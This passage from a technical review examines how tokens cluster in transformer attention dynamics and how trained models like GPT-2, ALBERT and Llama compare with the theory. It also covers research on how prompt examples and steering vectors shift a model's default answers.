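The factor $N$ is the number of possible distractions, and the exponential is the relative weight of each. With 1,024 tokens and $\beta=1$, the leak is at most 0.01% of a token's attention for a gap of 0.5, and at most 7% for a gap of 0.3. The lifetime of the clusters scales as the inverse of the leak. If we take the paper's scaling formula as exact, the clusters last about 29,000 layers with a gap of 0.5 and 48 with a gap of 0.3. A moderate change in how similar two groups are can therefore determine whether they stay separate throughout a real model.

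The paper also tests how a single large cluster responds when each token gets its own random push of size $\epsilon$. The outcome depended on $\beta\epsilon^2$, so doubling the push had the same effect as quadrupling the sharpness $\beta$. When $\beta\epsilon^2$ was small, the pushes averaged out and the tokens came together again. When it was large, each token attended to its nearest neighbours and the cluster broke into many small ones, all still close to the original direction.

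The model has no preferred direction, so nothing pulls a cluster back if all its tokens turn together. A steering vector added to every token could therefore last, even though the same vector added to one token would fade. But a value matrix with a spectral gap would bring the whole cluster back towards the matrix's strongest direction.

### How normalisation preserves differences within a group

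Tokens in the same group can still carry different information as long as their vectors differ. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, show that the speed at which these differences disappear depends on where the model normalises its vectors. If normalisation follows attention, every vector keeps length one. Near the end of the equiangular model, the remaining dissimilarity then shrinks at a rate of two per unit of depth:

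$$\frac{d}{dt}(1-\rho)\approx-2(1-\rho),\qquad\text{so}\quad 1-\rho\sim e^{-2t}.$$

If normalisation precedes attention, as in the Llama models, longer vectors turn more slowly. Once the tokens are nearly aligned, each layer adds about one unit of length in their common direction, so the length is about $t$ and the rate falls to $2/t$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(1-\rho)\approx-\frac{2}{t}(1-\rho),\qquad\text{so}\quad 1-\rho\sim\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

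The distance between two tokens is proportional to the square root of their dissimilarity, so it shrinks as $e^{-t}$ when normalisation follows attention and as $1/t$ when it precedes attention. Between layers 10 and 32, the distance falls to about three ten-billionths of its size in the first design, but only to 31% in the second. Details that distinguish one token from its neighbours would therefore practically vanish before the output in the first design, while a good part of them would survive in the second. Information shared by the whole group can survive in both, because the group's position may still depend on the context.

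These rates assume the same identity matrices in every layer. Karagodin and colleagues acknowledge that in networks with random weights, the vectors grow only as the square root of depth. Putting that growth into the same equation gives $1-\rho\sim e^{-4\sqrt t}$, faster than $1/t^2$ but slower than $e^{-2t}$. Normalising first therefore has an advantage in all these versions, but the size of that advantage in a trained model is uncertain.

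### A switching point between two groups

A small calculation shows how long-lived groups affect a token that an experimenter displaces. Suppose ten tokens sit at 0° on a circle and ten at 90°, with $\beta=5$ and identity matrices. Another token starts at 20°, and the experimenter turns it towards the group at 90°, then lets it move. The table gives its later position, calculated with the two groups held fixed, although each would move about 2° over five units of depth.

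| Size of the push | Position after the push | One unit later | Five units later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20° | 9° | 0.7° |
| 10° | 30° | 15° | 0.9° |
| 20° | 40° | 28° | 1.5° |
| 24° | 44° | 41° | 3.2° |
| 26° | 46° | 49° | 86.8° |
| 30° | 50° | 62° | 88.5° |

After one unit, the token's position still changes fairly smoothly with the size of the push. After five units, a push of 24° has changed the position by less than 3°, while a push of 26° has sent the token to the other group, so the border at 45° has become a switching point. This can happen before any token reaches its final position, and the two groups would merge in a deep enough model.

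Tokens can behave differently when the weight matrices are less regular than the identity. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) studies three tokens in two dimensions with unrestricted matrices. If $V$ combines rotation with a positive average stretch, the tokens can merge and then circle forever. If one of them is pushed, the effect fades, though all three may end up slightly ahead of or behind where they would have been. The paper also found strong numerical evidence that other matrices produce chaos, in which small differences grow.

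In a larger system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 growth rates that Mireles James computed were above 0.01 per unit of depth. At a rate of 0.01, a difference takes 69 units of depth to double, so chaos that slow would be hard to notice in 32 layers. Faster growth would matter, but these experiments use matrices chosen to show what is possible, not ones taken from trained models.

### Five predictions for language models

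The following predictions carry results about token positions over to a model's answers. They are inferences, since no theorem covers that step.

1. Small pushes inside a basin fade, while pushes across its border persist. As a push grows, the response should stay flat and then change abruptly. An S-shaped curve of probabilities is not enough to confirm this, because probabilities follow such a curve even when the log-odds rise in a straight line. If the log-odds do rise in a straight line, including at the point where the answer changes, the prediction fails. It also fails if small pushes usually grow from layer to layer. A push that turns a whole group together is a different case, because it can persist without crossing a border.

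2. Earlier tokens have more influence than later ones. Suppose causal masking applies, the tokens form one tight group, $V$ is the identity, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and those before it. A push to the token in place $i$ then fades at a rate of $1-1/i$. A push to the first token never fades, and the others follow it. Three units later, 22% of a push to the second token remains, and 7% of a push to the tenth. For a prompt, this means that an instruction should have more effect near the start. The prediction would be wrong if moving the same instruction to the end left its effect unchanged or made it stronger. A fair test also has to allow for the way a model encodes position, which can favour recent text for reasons unrelated to clustering.

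3. A larger spectral gap or more effective depth weakens context. Kuehn and Yoon and the other work on final cluster positions show why: both pull tokens closer to a direction that the weights determine, so fewer of the differences between prompts survive. To test this, one could compare models with similar attention sharpness and measure how far the same contexts shift their log-odds. Equal or larger shifts where the gap and the effective depth are greater would count against it. The comparison needs many prompts, because near a border extra depth can turn a small difference between contexts into a large one. Counting layers is not enough either, since they can differ in how far they move the tokens.

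4. Context close to the default deepens it. If the group at 0° in the example above grows from 10 tokens to 20, the switching point moves from 45° to 53°. The token that starts at 20° then needs a push of 33° instead of 25° to change groups. In a language model, text that agrees with the default should likewise increase the number of contrary examples needed to reverse it. If that number stayed the same or fell, the agreeing text would not have deepened the default, even if it made the default answer slightly more likely at first.

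5. The effect of a displacement depends on the layer where it is applied. In the example, a push of 10° still makes a difference of 6° one unit later, but only 0.2° after five. A push of 26° makes a difference of 40° after one unit and 86° after five. Small pushes should therefore have most effect in late layers, and pushes that just cross a border should have most effect when enough layers remain to carry the token to the other group. Experimenters should compare pushes of equal angle rather than vectors of equal length. When normalisation precedes attention, a vector of fixed length turns the token less in later layers, where the token's own vector is longer, but the turn also fades less. Within a tight group these two effects cancel. If pushes of equal angle had the same effect in every layer, or if small ones worked best in early layers, the evidence would be against this prediction.

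## Whether trained language models cluster as the theory predicts

The five predictions assume that tokens in a trained model move roughly like tokens in the idealised models. The first evidence for this came from ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it a paragraph from Wikipedia and plotted the similarity between every pair of tokens at each layer. The share of pairs with a similarity near 1 grew through the model's 24 layers, and grew further when they ran it for 48.

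*Part 1*, the first post in a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, counted the token pairs with a similarity above 0.9 in the same model. Their share stayed below about 30%, even after 48 layers, so the growing peak near 1 doesn't mean that most tokens have merged.

Koubbi and colleagues looked for clustering in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. They ran its 32 layers twice to make a 64-layer model, and gave it randomly generated English sentences and a Wikipedia article. The average similarity between tokens approached 1 as they passed through the added layers. The effect was stronger for the random sentences, and the researchers saw no clear clustering for the article. The tokens therefore came close to merging only after the layer where the real model produces its answer. In the second pass, the first layer received vectors that had already gone through all 32 layers, which never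 happened in training.

The weights of Llama 2 don't match the theory well either. Koubbi and colleagues found that very few of its attention layers satisfy the assumptions of their theorems. The eigenvalues of its value matrices resembled those of a matrix of independent random numbers, apart from some outliers, mostly in the early layers. Most eigenvalues of such a random matrix are complex, so it rotates vectors as well as stretching them, and its largest eigenvalues have similar sizes. The tokens therefore have no single strongest direction to gather at, except perhaps where there are outliers. In ALBERT, by contrast, the attention heads the researchers plotted had a clear spectral gap.

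### Trained and random weights compared

The LessWrong experiments covered four sizes of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, two sizes of ALBERT, and BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The nine prompts, of up to about 512 tokens, were a pair of unrelated sentences, an article on Charlotte Brontë, a letter from the American Civil War, an academic text, a passage from the *Iliad*, one from Camus in French, Python code, mathematical notation and, as a control, a long row of full stops. The experiments also included copies of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT Base with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones.

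They divided each token's vector by its length and took the inner product of every pair. The table gives the share of pairs whose inner product was above 0.9, as *Part 1* reports it.

| Model | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | up to 87–97% | not tested |
| GPT-2 Large | about 1–16% | about 75% |
| ALBERT Base, at its trained depth of 12 layers | about 0% | 100% by layer 3 |
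| ALBERT Base, run further | about 100% | 100% |
| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 layers | below 30% | not tested |

In both models that were compared with a random copy, training kept the tokens apart. The evidence is clearest in ALBERT Base, where training prevented a collapse only over the 12 layers the model was trained with. Its tokens continued to occupy many dimensions through those layers, but the number then fell. By about layer 20, all the tokens had practically the same vector, and the model could only have repeated one or two words.

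GPT-2 Small is a problem for the general claim that training resists collapse. On ordinary prompts, it had a larger share of token pairs with similarity above 0.9 than the random copy of GPT-2 Large did. Without a random copy of the small model, it is unclear whether training raised or lowered its similarities. In the idealised models with fixed weights, tokens merge more as layers are added, but GPT-2 Large has three times as many layers as GPT-2 Small and far fewer similar pairs. Depth alone therefore doesn't predict how much tokens cluster in a trained model.

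To find separate groups, the experimenters used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. It increases the distances around isolated tokens, connects all the tokens with the shortest possible network of links, and then cuts the links from longest to shortest. Groups that stay together over a wide range of cuts count as clusters, and tokens outside these groups count as noise. The experimenters let as few as two tokens form a cluster, to detect the first mergers.

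About half the tokens were in clusters. The share was slightly lower with trained weights than with random ones, but the difference was within the random model's normal variation. Training had a clearer effect on the number of clusters and how tightly they were packed. All the trained models had about 50 clusters, while random GPT-2 Large had fewer than 35. In a 450-token prompt, 50 clusters containing half the tokens would average four or five members each. Groups this small are weak evidence for the theory, because an algorithm that accepts pairs can find small clusters even among scattered points. The missing control is a count of the clusters the algorithm finds in artificial vectors with the same average similarity but no groups.

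From about the seventh layer of trained GPT-2 Large, unclustered tokens received almost 90% of the attention, although they made up about half of the text. In the theory of metastable clusters, by contrast, a token attends mainly to its own cluster. The experimenters suggest that a token in a fixed position, such as a start marker, may attract much of the attention that went to unclustered tokens.

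A second measurement seems to contradict this. The experimenters treated attention as a network of links between tokens and calculated how easily it splits into two parts. It split more easily with trained weights than with random ones, which suggests that tokens attend mostly within groups. But they had first rescaled the attention so that every token received the same total, which removes the dominance of a few tokens, so both results can be true. Tokens in a group that attend to one another also need not have similar vectors.

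With random weights, the interaction energy rose steadily, as the theory predicts when $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the identity. With trained weights, it fell in some layers for every model, prompt and sharpness tested. In GPT-2 Large, the tokens moved apart through most of the network and came closer again only near the end. This rules out a purely attractive force, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the energy rises for trained matrices.

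The random copies can't show that attention causes the collapse, because a random feed-forward network also makes tokens more alike. If the network sets negative numbers to zero between its two matrices, inputs at right angles come out with an average similarity of about 0.32. GPT-2 uses a smooth version of that function. Running the random model once without attention and once without the feed-forward networks would separate the two causes.

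*Part 1* also reports that similar clusters formed and changed at similar layers for different prompts, and concludes that the weights and architecture drive clustering, rather than the prompt. Clustering at similar layers would fit that conclusion, but it doesn't show that different prompts lead to the same final positions.

The largest model in these experiments, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights and dates from 2019. Only two models were compared with a random copy, and the experimenters left for later posts the question of what role the clusters play in the model's answers. None of these results connects a cluster to a trained disposition. Even with the measurements on Llama 2, the evidence covers only models up to 2023, so it is unclear how far it applies to the much larger models of 2025 and 2026.

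### High similarity without clusters

Tokens can have very similar directions without having gathered. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $e_i$, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. If the individual parts have the same length, the similarity of any two tokens is

$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|e\|^2}.$$

When the shared part is three times as long as the individual parts, every pair has a similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the shared part reduces every similarity to zero, which shows that there were no groups.

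This could explain part of the disagreement between the measurements. With many tokens, the average similarity between two tokens is nearly the square of the length of the average direction, so Farid's figures for trained GPT-2 correspond to an average similarity of about 0.58 to 0.76. Much of that similarity was already present in the learned starting vectors.

Very long vectors can also distort the effective number of dimensions, a measure that is high when the tokens vary about equally in many directions and falls to one when they all lie along a single line. *Part 1* gives about 1.6 for GPT-2 Small and 5 to 55 for GPT-2 Large, while a later write-up of the same experiments gives about 250 for trained models in general. A difference in how the vectors were scaled most likely explains the gap, because the vectors in *Part 1* have unequal lengths and a few very long ones could dominate its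 figures.

The part that all the token vectors share contributes the same amount to the log-odds for every token, so each vector's individual part matters more to the model's answer than the overall similarity does. A fair test of clustering should therefore subtract the average vector before comparing the tokens.

### Positional encoding and shared heads

The basic equation gives tokens a place in the text only through their starting vectors. Real models often add information about position inside every attention layer, and this can affect clustering. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, begin with attention without normalisation. Write $W$ for $Q^{\top}K$ divided by the usual scaling factor, and let $B=WV^{-1}$. Their equation then becomes

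$$B\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\nabla f(x_i),\qquad f(u)=\log\sum_j e^{\langle u,\,Wx_j\rangle}.$$

The function $f$ is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), so the difference between its gradients at two tokens never has a negative inner product with the displacement between them. If $B$ is symmetric, then $\langle x_i-x_j,\,B(x_i-x_j)\rangle$ never decreases. When all the eigenvalues of $B$ are positive, this quantity is a squared distance, and the tokens can't come closer in that measure. When all the eigenvalues are negative, its negative is a squared distance, and the tokens can't move apart in that measure.

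Neither case describes a trained model. The researchers examined GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama 2 13B and found that almost exactly half the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $B$ were positive in each. A copy of GPT-2 XL with fresh random weights gave the same result, so this statistic can't be used to tell what training changed.

In GPT-2 without normalisation and feed-forward networks, the lengths of token vectors and the distances between them grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the complete model, both grew in the early layers and then levelled off or fell. Tokens can cluster even as the distances between them grow, because a cluster consists of vectors with nearly the same direction. For example, if two vectors double in length at every layer while the angle between them shrinks by a third, the distance between them grows by about a third per layer even though their directions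 converge.

Pham and colleagues also trained small language models with restrictions on the attention matrices. In the simplified equation, one restriction makes tokens shrink towards zero and another makes them grow. The models were compared by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the unrestricted model had a perplexity of 32.37. The model with the shrinking restriction did worse, at 33.05, and the one with the growing restriction did slightly better, at 32.07.

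The results of Pham and colleagues count against vectors that shrink to zero, but they are compatible with clusters being useful. If $B$ and $W$ are symmetric, the shrinking restriction makes all the eigenvalues of $V$ negative, and on the sphere a negative $V$ tends to push tokens apart. The growing restriction makes them all positive, which favours groups with a common direction. Pham and colleagues saw such groups in the later layers of their model, even with normalisation and feed-forward networks. The difference between the two restrictions was only about 3%, perhaps because normalisation and the feed-forward networks compensated for most of the restrictions' effect.

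Rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score then depends on how far apart two tokens are in the text. Pham and colleagues removed normalisation and feed-forward networks and found that distances and lengths grew faster with rotary encoding than with an older method that adds a fixed code for each position.

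Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables*, explain how rotation can prevent a complete collapse. Their model uses the same weights at every depth, and the interaction between the tokens at positions $s$ and $t$ depends on $\langle x_s,\,R_{\omega(t-s)}x_t\rangle$, where $R$ rotates a vector by the given angle. If the token at each position $s$ is placed at $R_{-\omega s}u$, for any fixed direction $u$, then $R_{\omega(t-s)}$ rotates $x_t$ onto $x_s$ and the inner product is 1 for every pair. The energy is then at its maximum with the tokens spread along a circle, so maximizing it does not require them to meet.

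The model also rotates the vectors that attention passes on, whereas ordinary rotary encoding rotates only the queries and keys. In the arrangement above, each position ends with the same direction whichever word started there. This would preserve the order of the text even if its content were lost, so context could lose its influence without a collapse.

Imaizumi and colleagues extend the argument to fixed prompt tokens and prove that these can produce practically any final distribution, provided the interaction is designed for that distribution. A user who can only choose the words of a prompt can't design the interaction, because training has already set it.

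Nguyen and colleagues saw tokens gather at opposite points in a random-weight simulation that used grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The language models Llama 3 and Mistral also use this method. In the simulation, four query heads shared a single key-value head, so all four had the same $V$ and little room to pull tokens in different directions. The result may therefore not carry over to trained models with several key-value heads.

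### How training can drive tokens out of a cluster

Most clustering theorems treat the weights as given. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, instead study how tokens move when the feed-forward weights are trained. They find three phases: attention first gathers the tokens into a cluster, the cluster persists through most of the network, and the trained feed-forward network drives the tokens out of it near the last layers.

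The model describes how a distribution of tokens moves on the sphere, with a little random noise. Attention uses the same symmetric matrix $V=Q^{\top}K$ at every depth. All the eigenvalues of $V$ are positive, and the largest, $\lambda_1$, corresponds to a single direction $\xi$. The feed-forward network has the form $W_t\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ computes fixed features of a token $x$ and the matrix $W_t$ can vary with depth $t$. Training changes only $W_t$.

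Without the feed-forward network, the tokens move towards lower values of the energy

$$F(\mu)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Ent}(\mu)-\frac12\iint e^{\langle x,\,Vy\rangle}\,d\mu(x)\,d\mu(y).$$

The first term, of strength $\varepsilon$, represents the noise and is lower when the tokens are spread out. The second term is lower when tokens lie close together along directions that $V$ stretches strongly. Its sign is opposite to that of the interaction energy used earlier, so attention now moves the tokens to reduce it.

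When the noise is weak, the energy has exactly two lowest points, which is why the researchers call it a double well. In one of them, nearly all the tokens lie close to $\xi$, and in the other close to $-\xi$. Every other equilibrium lies higher by at least about

$$\Delta_0=\frac12\min\{\sinh\lambda_1,\;e^{\lambda_1}-e^{\lambda_2}\}.$$

Both terms follow from simple arrangements of the tokens without noise. If all the tokens sit at $\xi$, the energy is $-\frac12e^{\lambda_1}$. It increases by $\frac12\sinh\lambda_1$ if half of them sit at each pole instead, and by $\frac12(e^{\lambda_1}-e^{\lambda_2})$ if they all sit at the second-strongest direction. The barrier is the smaller of these two increases. For $\lambda_1=1$, it is 0.59 when $\lambda_2=0.2$, 0.40 when $\lambda_2=0.65$ and 0.07 when $\lambda_2=0.95$. A small spectral gap therefore makes the wells shallow.

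Training minimises the error at the last layer plus a penalty on the feed-forward weights, $\frac{\kappa}{2}\int\|W_t\|^2dt$. This penalty is called regularisation, and in practice it discourages large weights. It also limits how far the feed-forward network can lift the tokens. The trained weights can't have a higher total cost than zero weights, so the penalty can't exceed $R$, the difference between the largest and smallest possible error. Let $D_0$ be the starting energy above the minimum, and $C$ the largest squared length of the features $\sigma(x)$. The theorem requires

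$$D_0+\frac{2C}{\kappa}R<\Delta_0\qquad\text{and}\qquad R<\frac{\kappa}{8C}\Delta_0 .$$

Under the first condition, the starting energy plus the most the feed-forward network can add stays below the barrier. Under the second, the regularisation penalty for moving the tokens from one well to the other outweighs any resulting reduction in the final error. Stronger regularisation makes both conditions easier to meet. When both hold, the tokens stay in one well throughout the plateau, and even their late escape doesn't take them over the barrier.

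They leave the cluster late because an early push is wasted. Suppose attention removes a displacement at a rate of 0.25 per unit of depth. A push ten units before the end costs as much as one in the last layer, but only 8% of it reaches the output. The cheapest strategy is to let attention act undisturbed and push at the end, where the network stops before attention can pull the tokens back. For a sufficiently deep network, the energy above the minimum is then at most

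$$C'\big(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\big),$$

where $T$ is the total depth and $C'$ and $a$ don't depend on it. The first term describes the clustering near the input and the second the escape near the output. In between, both are tiny. Control theorists call such a path a turnpike, after the motorway that a driver joins early and leaves late on a long journey.

The escape can appear before training reaches the best possible weights. Isobe and colleagues start with the feed-forward weights at zero and all the tokens in one well, then take a single step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce the error. The error signal fades as it travels backwards from the output, so this step changes the last layers most. They prove that it can move the tokens out of the cluster near the end of the network, unless the error has no slope at the clustered state.

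### How well the three phases hold up

The researchers simulated 64 tokens on a circle over 80 units of depth. The tokens started near $\xi$ and were trained to end at right angles to it. In all 20 runs, the tokens gathered, stayed together, and then turned by an average of 89° near the end. Ten units before the output, the energy had made only about 9% of its total rise. When the depth grew from 40 to 120 units, the plateau, during which the tokens stayed together, lengthened from 32 to 110 units, while the last phase grew from about 5 to 8. A smaller $\lambda_2$, and so a larger spectral gap, gave a steadier plateau and a sharper escape from it.

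Whether all three phases appeared depended on where the tokens started. When they started at random places all over the circle, they settled in a single well in 13 of 20 runs, and 11 of those showed all three phases. In six runs they remained split between the wells, and none of these showed all three. The three-phase pattern also disappeared under stronger noise.

These simulations don't meet the theorem's conditions. With $\lambda_2=0.65$ and an error that can range from 0 to 2, the second condition requires $\kappa$ above about $40C$. The researchers set $\kappa$ to zero in most runs and to 0.01 in one check. The pattern therefore seems to need much less regularisation than the proof requires, but the simulations don't test the energy threshold.

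A more basic limitation is that the feed-forward weights are fitted to only one input distribution. A language model must use the same weights for every prompt, and the best path for one prompt may be a bad one for another. Training in this model also leaves attention unchanged, whereas real training could reduce clustering directly by changing $Q$, $K$ and $V$.

Isobe and colleagues mention some parallels in trained models but don't claim to explain them. Other researchers have found that removing large blocks of middle layers does little damage, while changing the first and last layers does more. This could reflect a long plateau, or middle layers that make small, partly redundant improvements to a prediction.

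The LessWrong measurements match the theory's predicted timing, but not its predicted direction. In the GPT-2 models, the effective number of dimensions fell over the first few layers, then mostly rose slowly, and dropped abruptly at the end. This fits the predicted pattern of an early change, a long, slow stretch and a late change. But tokens in GPT-2 Large spread out during the long stretch and came together at the end, whereas the theory predicts that they stay together and then leave. The comparison isn't decisive, because the similarities between tokens don't change when their cluster turns as a whole. A proper test would track each cluster's position as well as the similarities within it.

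### What this means for context and trained dispositions

If trained models had a late phase of this kind, a disposition could affect a model's answers mainly through the last feed-forward networks, which push a token the same way whatever context brought it to its position. This is an inference from the theory, since Isobe and colleagues study token distributions rather than answers.

The long plateau would also limit how much context could survive. If differences between two prompts also shrank at a rate of 0.25 on the plateau, 70 units of depth would reduce them to less than a ten-millionth of their original size. Language models commonly calculate with about three significant digits, so a late feed-forward network could not recover those differences, even if the tokens escaped the cluster. In the theory, context would still matter through the choice of well, and through any differences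 that arose or survived near the end.

The measurements give a better reason to expect context to last longer than attention-only models imply. Trained ALBERT Base and GPT-2 Large kept their tokens much further apart than the random copies did, so more details could survive until the output. But the measurements compare different tokens in one prompt, while the influence of context depends on how the same token differs between prompts. Tokens could form a tight cluster whose position depends heavily on the context, or stay well separated in an arrangement that hardly depends on it.

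An experiment could settle this by putting the same question after many different contexts and comparing the last token's vectors at each layer, after subtracting the average vector. If clustering erases context, the vectors should converge with depth, and they should converge faster in a model with random weights than in a trained one. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward networks with their averages over many prompts would show how much of the default answer depends on those networks.

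Liu's experiments with identical labels suggest that the order can also be reversed. In those experiments, the trained answer led in the middle layers and the label from the context replaced it later, so late feed-forward networks can't be the only place where trained dispositions enter.

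## How prompt examples and steering vectors shift default answers

Researchers can also study how context affects a model's answers without looking at token positions, by varying the number of examples in a prompt and recording how the probability of an answer changes. Bigelow and colleagues did this in the most detail in their character experiment, where they also used activation steering to move the model off its default. They used the results to build a formula for how many examples it takes to reverse a default answer. The formula works without clusters or basins, so the particle picture may not be needed to explain such reversals.

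### Examples and steering in one experiment

The experiment covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each of the five questionnaires has 1,000 items. A character with the trait or belief would answer Yes to half of them and No to the rest, so a model can't match the character by copying one word from the examples. The researchers tested 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128. For each number, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, put a random question after each sequence, and averaged the probability of the answer that fits the character.

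To compute the steering vector, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token of questions followed by the character's answer and subtracted the corresponding average for the opposite answer. They multiplied this vector by a strength $m$ and added it to the activations at the layer that had responded most in a short trial. This was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

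Compared with no steering, a positive $m$ made the S-shaped curve of the character's answers rise after fewer examples, and a negative $m$ made it rise after more.

### The Bayesian formula

Bigelow and colleagues explain these curves with Bayes' rule. They assume that the model weighs two hypotheses, that the speaker is this character and that it isn't. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the log-odds of the character's answer become

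$$L=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The trained default $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, written earlier as $L(y\mid\varnothing)$. $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ sets how much evidence they carry, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. The steering strength $m$ is multiplied by a constant $a$. The example and steering terms make up the shift $\Delta$.

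The steering term assumes that a direction in the activations represents the character and that the rest of the network responds linearly to that direction. Under this assumption, adding $m$ times the direction changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context. The researchers therefore describe steering as a change to the prior, and examples as evidence.

If all examples are independent and equally informative, the evidence under Bayes' rule grows in proportion to $N$, so the rule alone would not give the exponent $1-\alpha$. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) confirms this linear growth in a controlled simulation with up to 64 examples. The evidence stayed at zero when the examples fitted two competing tasks equally well. Language models usually gain less from later examples. Based on earlier measurements, Bigelow and colleagues took the remaining error on the $n$-th example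 to shrink roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. Under Bayes' rule these terms add, which gives $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ describes how the model departs from an ideal learner.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same expression for a different task, in which a model reads the steps of a walk through an arbitrary network and must predict a possible next step. Returns diminish there for a different reason, which is that neighbouring steps are correlated and partly repeat the same information.

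The default and the alternative are equally likely when $L=0$, which happens at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ (invented numbers). Without steering, the crossover comes at $4^2=16$ examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds leaves a gap of 2 and lowers the crossover to 4 examples, while steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. The table gives the probability of the character's answer.

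| Examples | No steering | Steering worth +2 | Steering worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 99.8% | 88% |

Steering in one direction reduces the number of examples needed by 12, while the same amount of steering in the other direction increases it by 20, because each later example adds less evidence. For the same reason, stronger defaults take disproportionately more examples to reverse. Doubling the default's strength to $b=-8$ would quadruple the crossover to 64 examples. If evidence grew linearly with the number of examples, the crossovers for $b=-4$ and $b=-8$ would be at 4 and 8 examples.

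### How well the formula fits

For each model and questionnaire, the researchers fitted the formula's four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the averages they had left out.

| Model and task | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
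|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five characters | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five characters | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five characters | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, characters | 0.98 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permuted news labels | 0.96 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits with a high default | 0.87 | not given |

The 70-billion-parameter model began to match the characters after only a few examples, and the formula fitted it equally well. The fit was weakest for traits such as an interest in science, which the model readily affirms by default.

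These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the missing values mostly lay between steering strengths used in the fit. The researchers never held out a range of example counts, so the results don't show that a curve fitted to 32 examples would predict the effect of 128. Correlations between probabilities also hide errors near 0 and 1, where even large shifts in log-odds barely change the probability.

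The formula fails when steering is too strong. It predicts that a larger $m$ always makes the character's answer more likely, but beyond some strength the probability fell back towards 50%, even after many examples. The limit varied between questionnaires. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers report the predicted pattern for strengths between −3 and 3 on the three darker characters and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Normalisation may explain part of this failure. When the added vector is much longer than the token's own, their sum points in nearly the same direction as the added vector and retains little information from the context.

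Steering also worked only in one or a few layers, and the formula has no term for the layer. It had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the trait non-linearly or hardly at all, or that their method of making vectors failed to capture it. They also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. These vectors worked less well than vectors of the same length computed from a single question, and the researchers could not explain why.

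### Defaults that come from the meaning of a word

In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels in prompt examples barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models took the format from the examples and the answer from their training. A year later, Wei and colleagues reported that large models could follow systematically swapped labels, while small models kept to the words' usual meanings.

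Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured both influences in the same models. They gave base models twelve labelled sentences on simple distinctions, such as animals against food or English against Spanish. Each prompt came in one version with the natural labels and one with the two labels exchanged. If $R$ is the part of the log-odds that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

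$$L_{\text{natural}}=R+P,\qquad L_{\text{swapped}}=R-P.$$

Both measurements are log-odds of the label that the examples support. Half their sum is $R$, and half their difference is $P$. The last column below converts the average log-odds into a probability between the two labels.

| Qwen3 base model | $R$, from the examples | $P$, from word meaning | Log-odds of the swapped label | As a probability |
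|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 74% |

Larger models therefore have both a stronger default and a stronger response to the examples, and they follow the swap more often because the response grows faster. In the 4-billion-weight model, instruction training raised the response to 7.30 and the default to 6.75, so the swapped label still led by only 0.55. A model that is extremely confident when examples and meaning agree can be nearly undecided when they conflict.

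This fits Krishna Kumar's result that eight swapped examples almost cancelled the default. A single swapped example lowered accuracy on the film reviews by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so the effect grew with the number of examples. The pattern was different for news stories with four possible topics, where swapped examples lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 43.9% but only 20.8% of the answers followed the new labelling. About a third of the answers were wrong under both the original and new labelling. A formula with two hypotheses cannot represent that third outcome, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only two concepts at a time.

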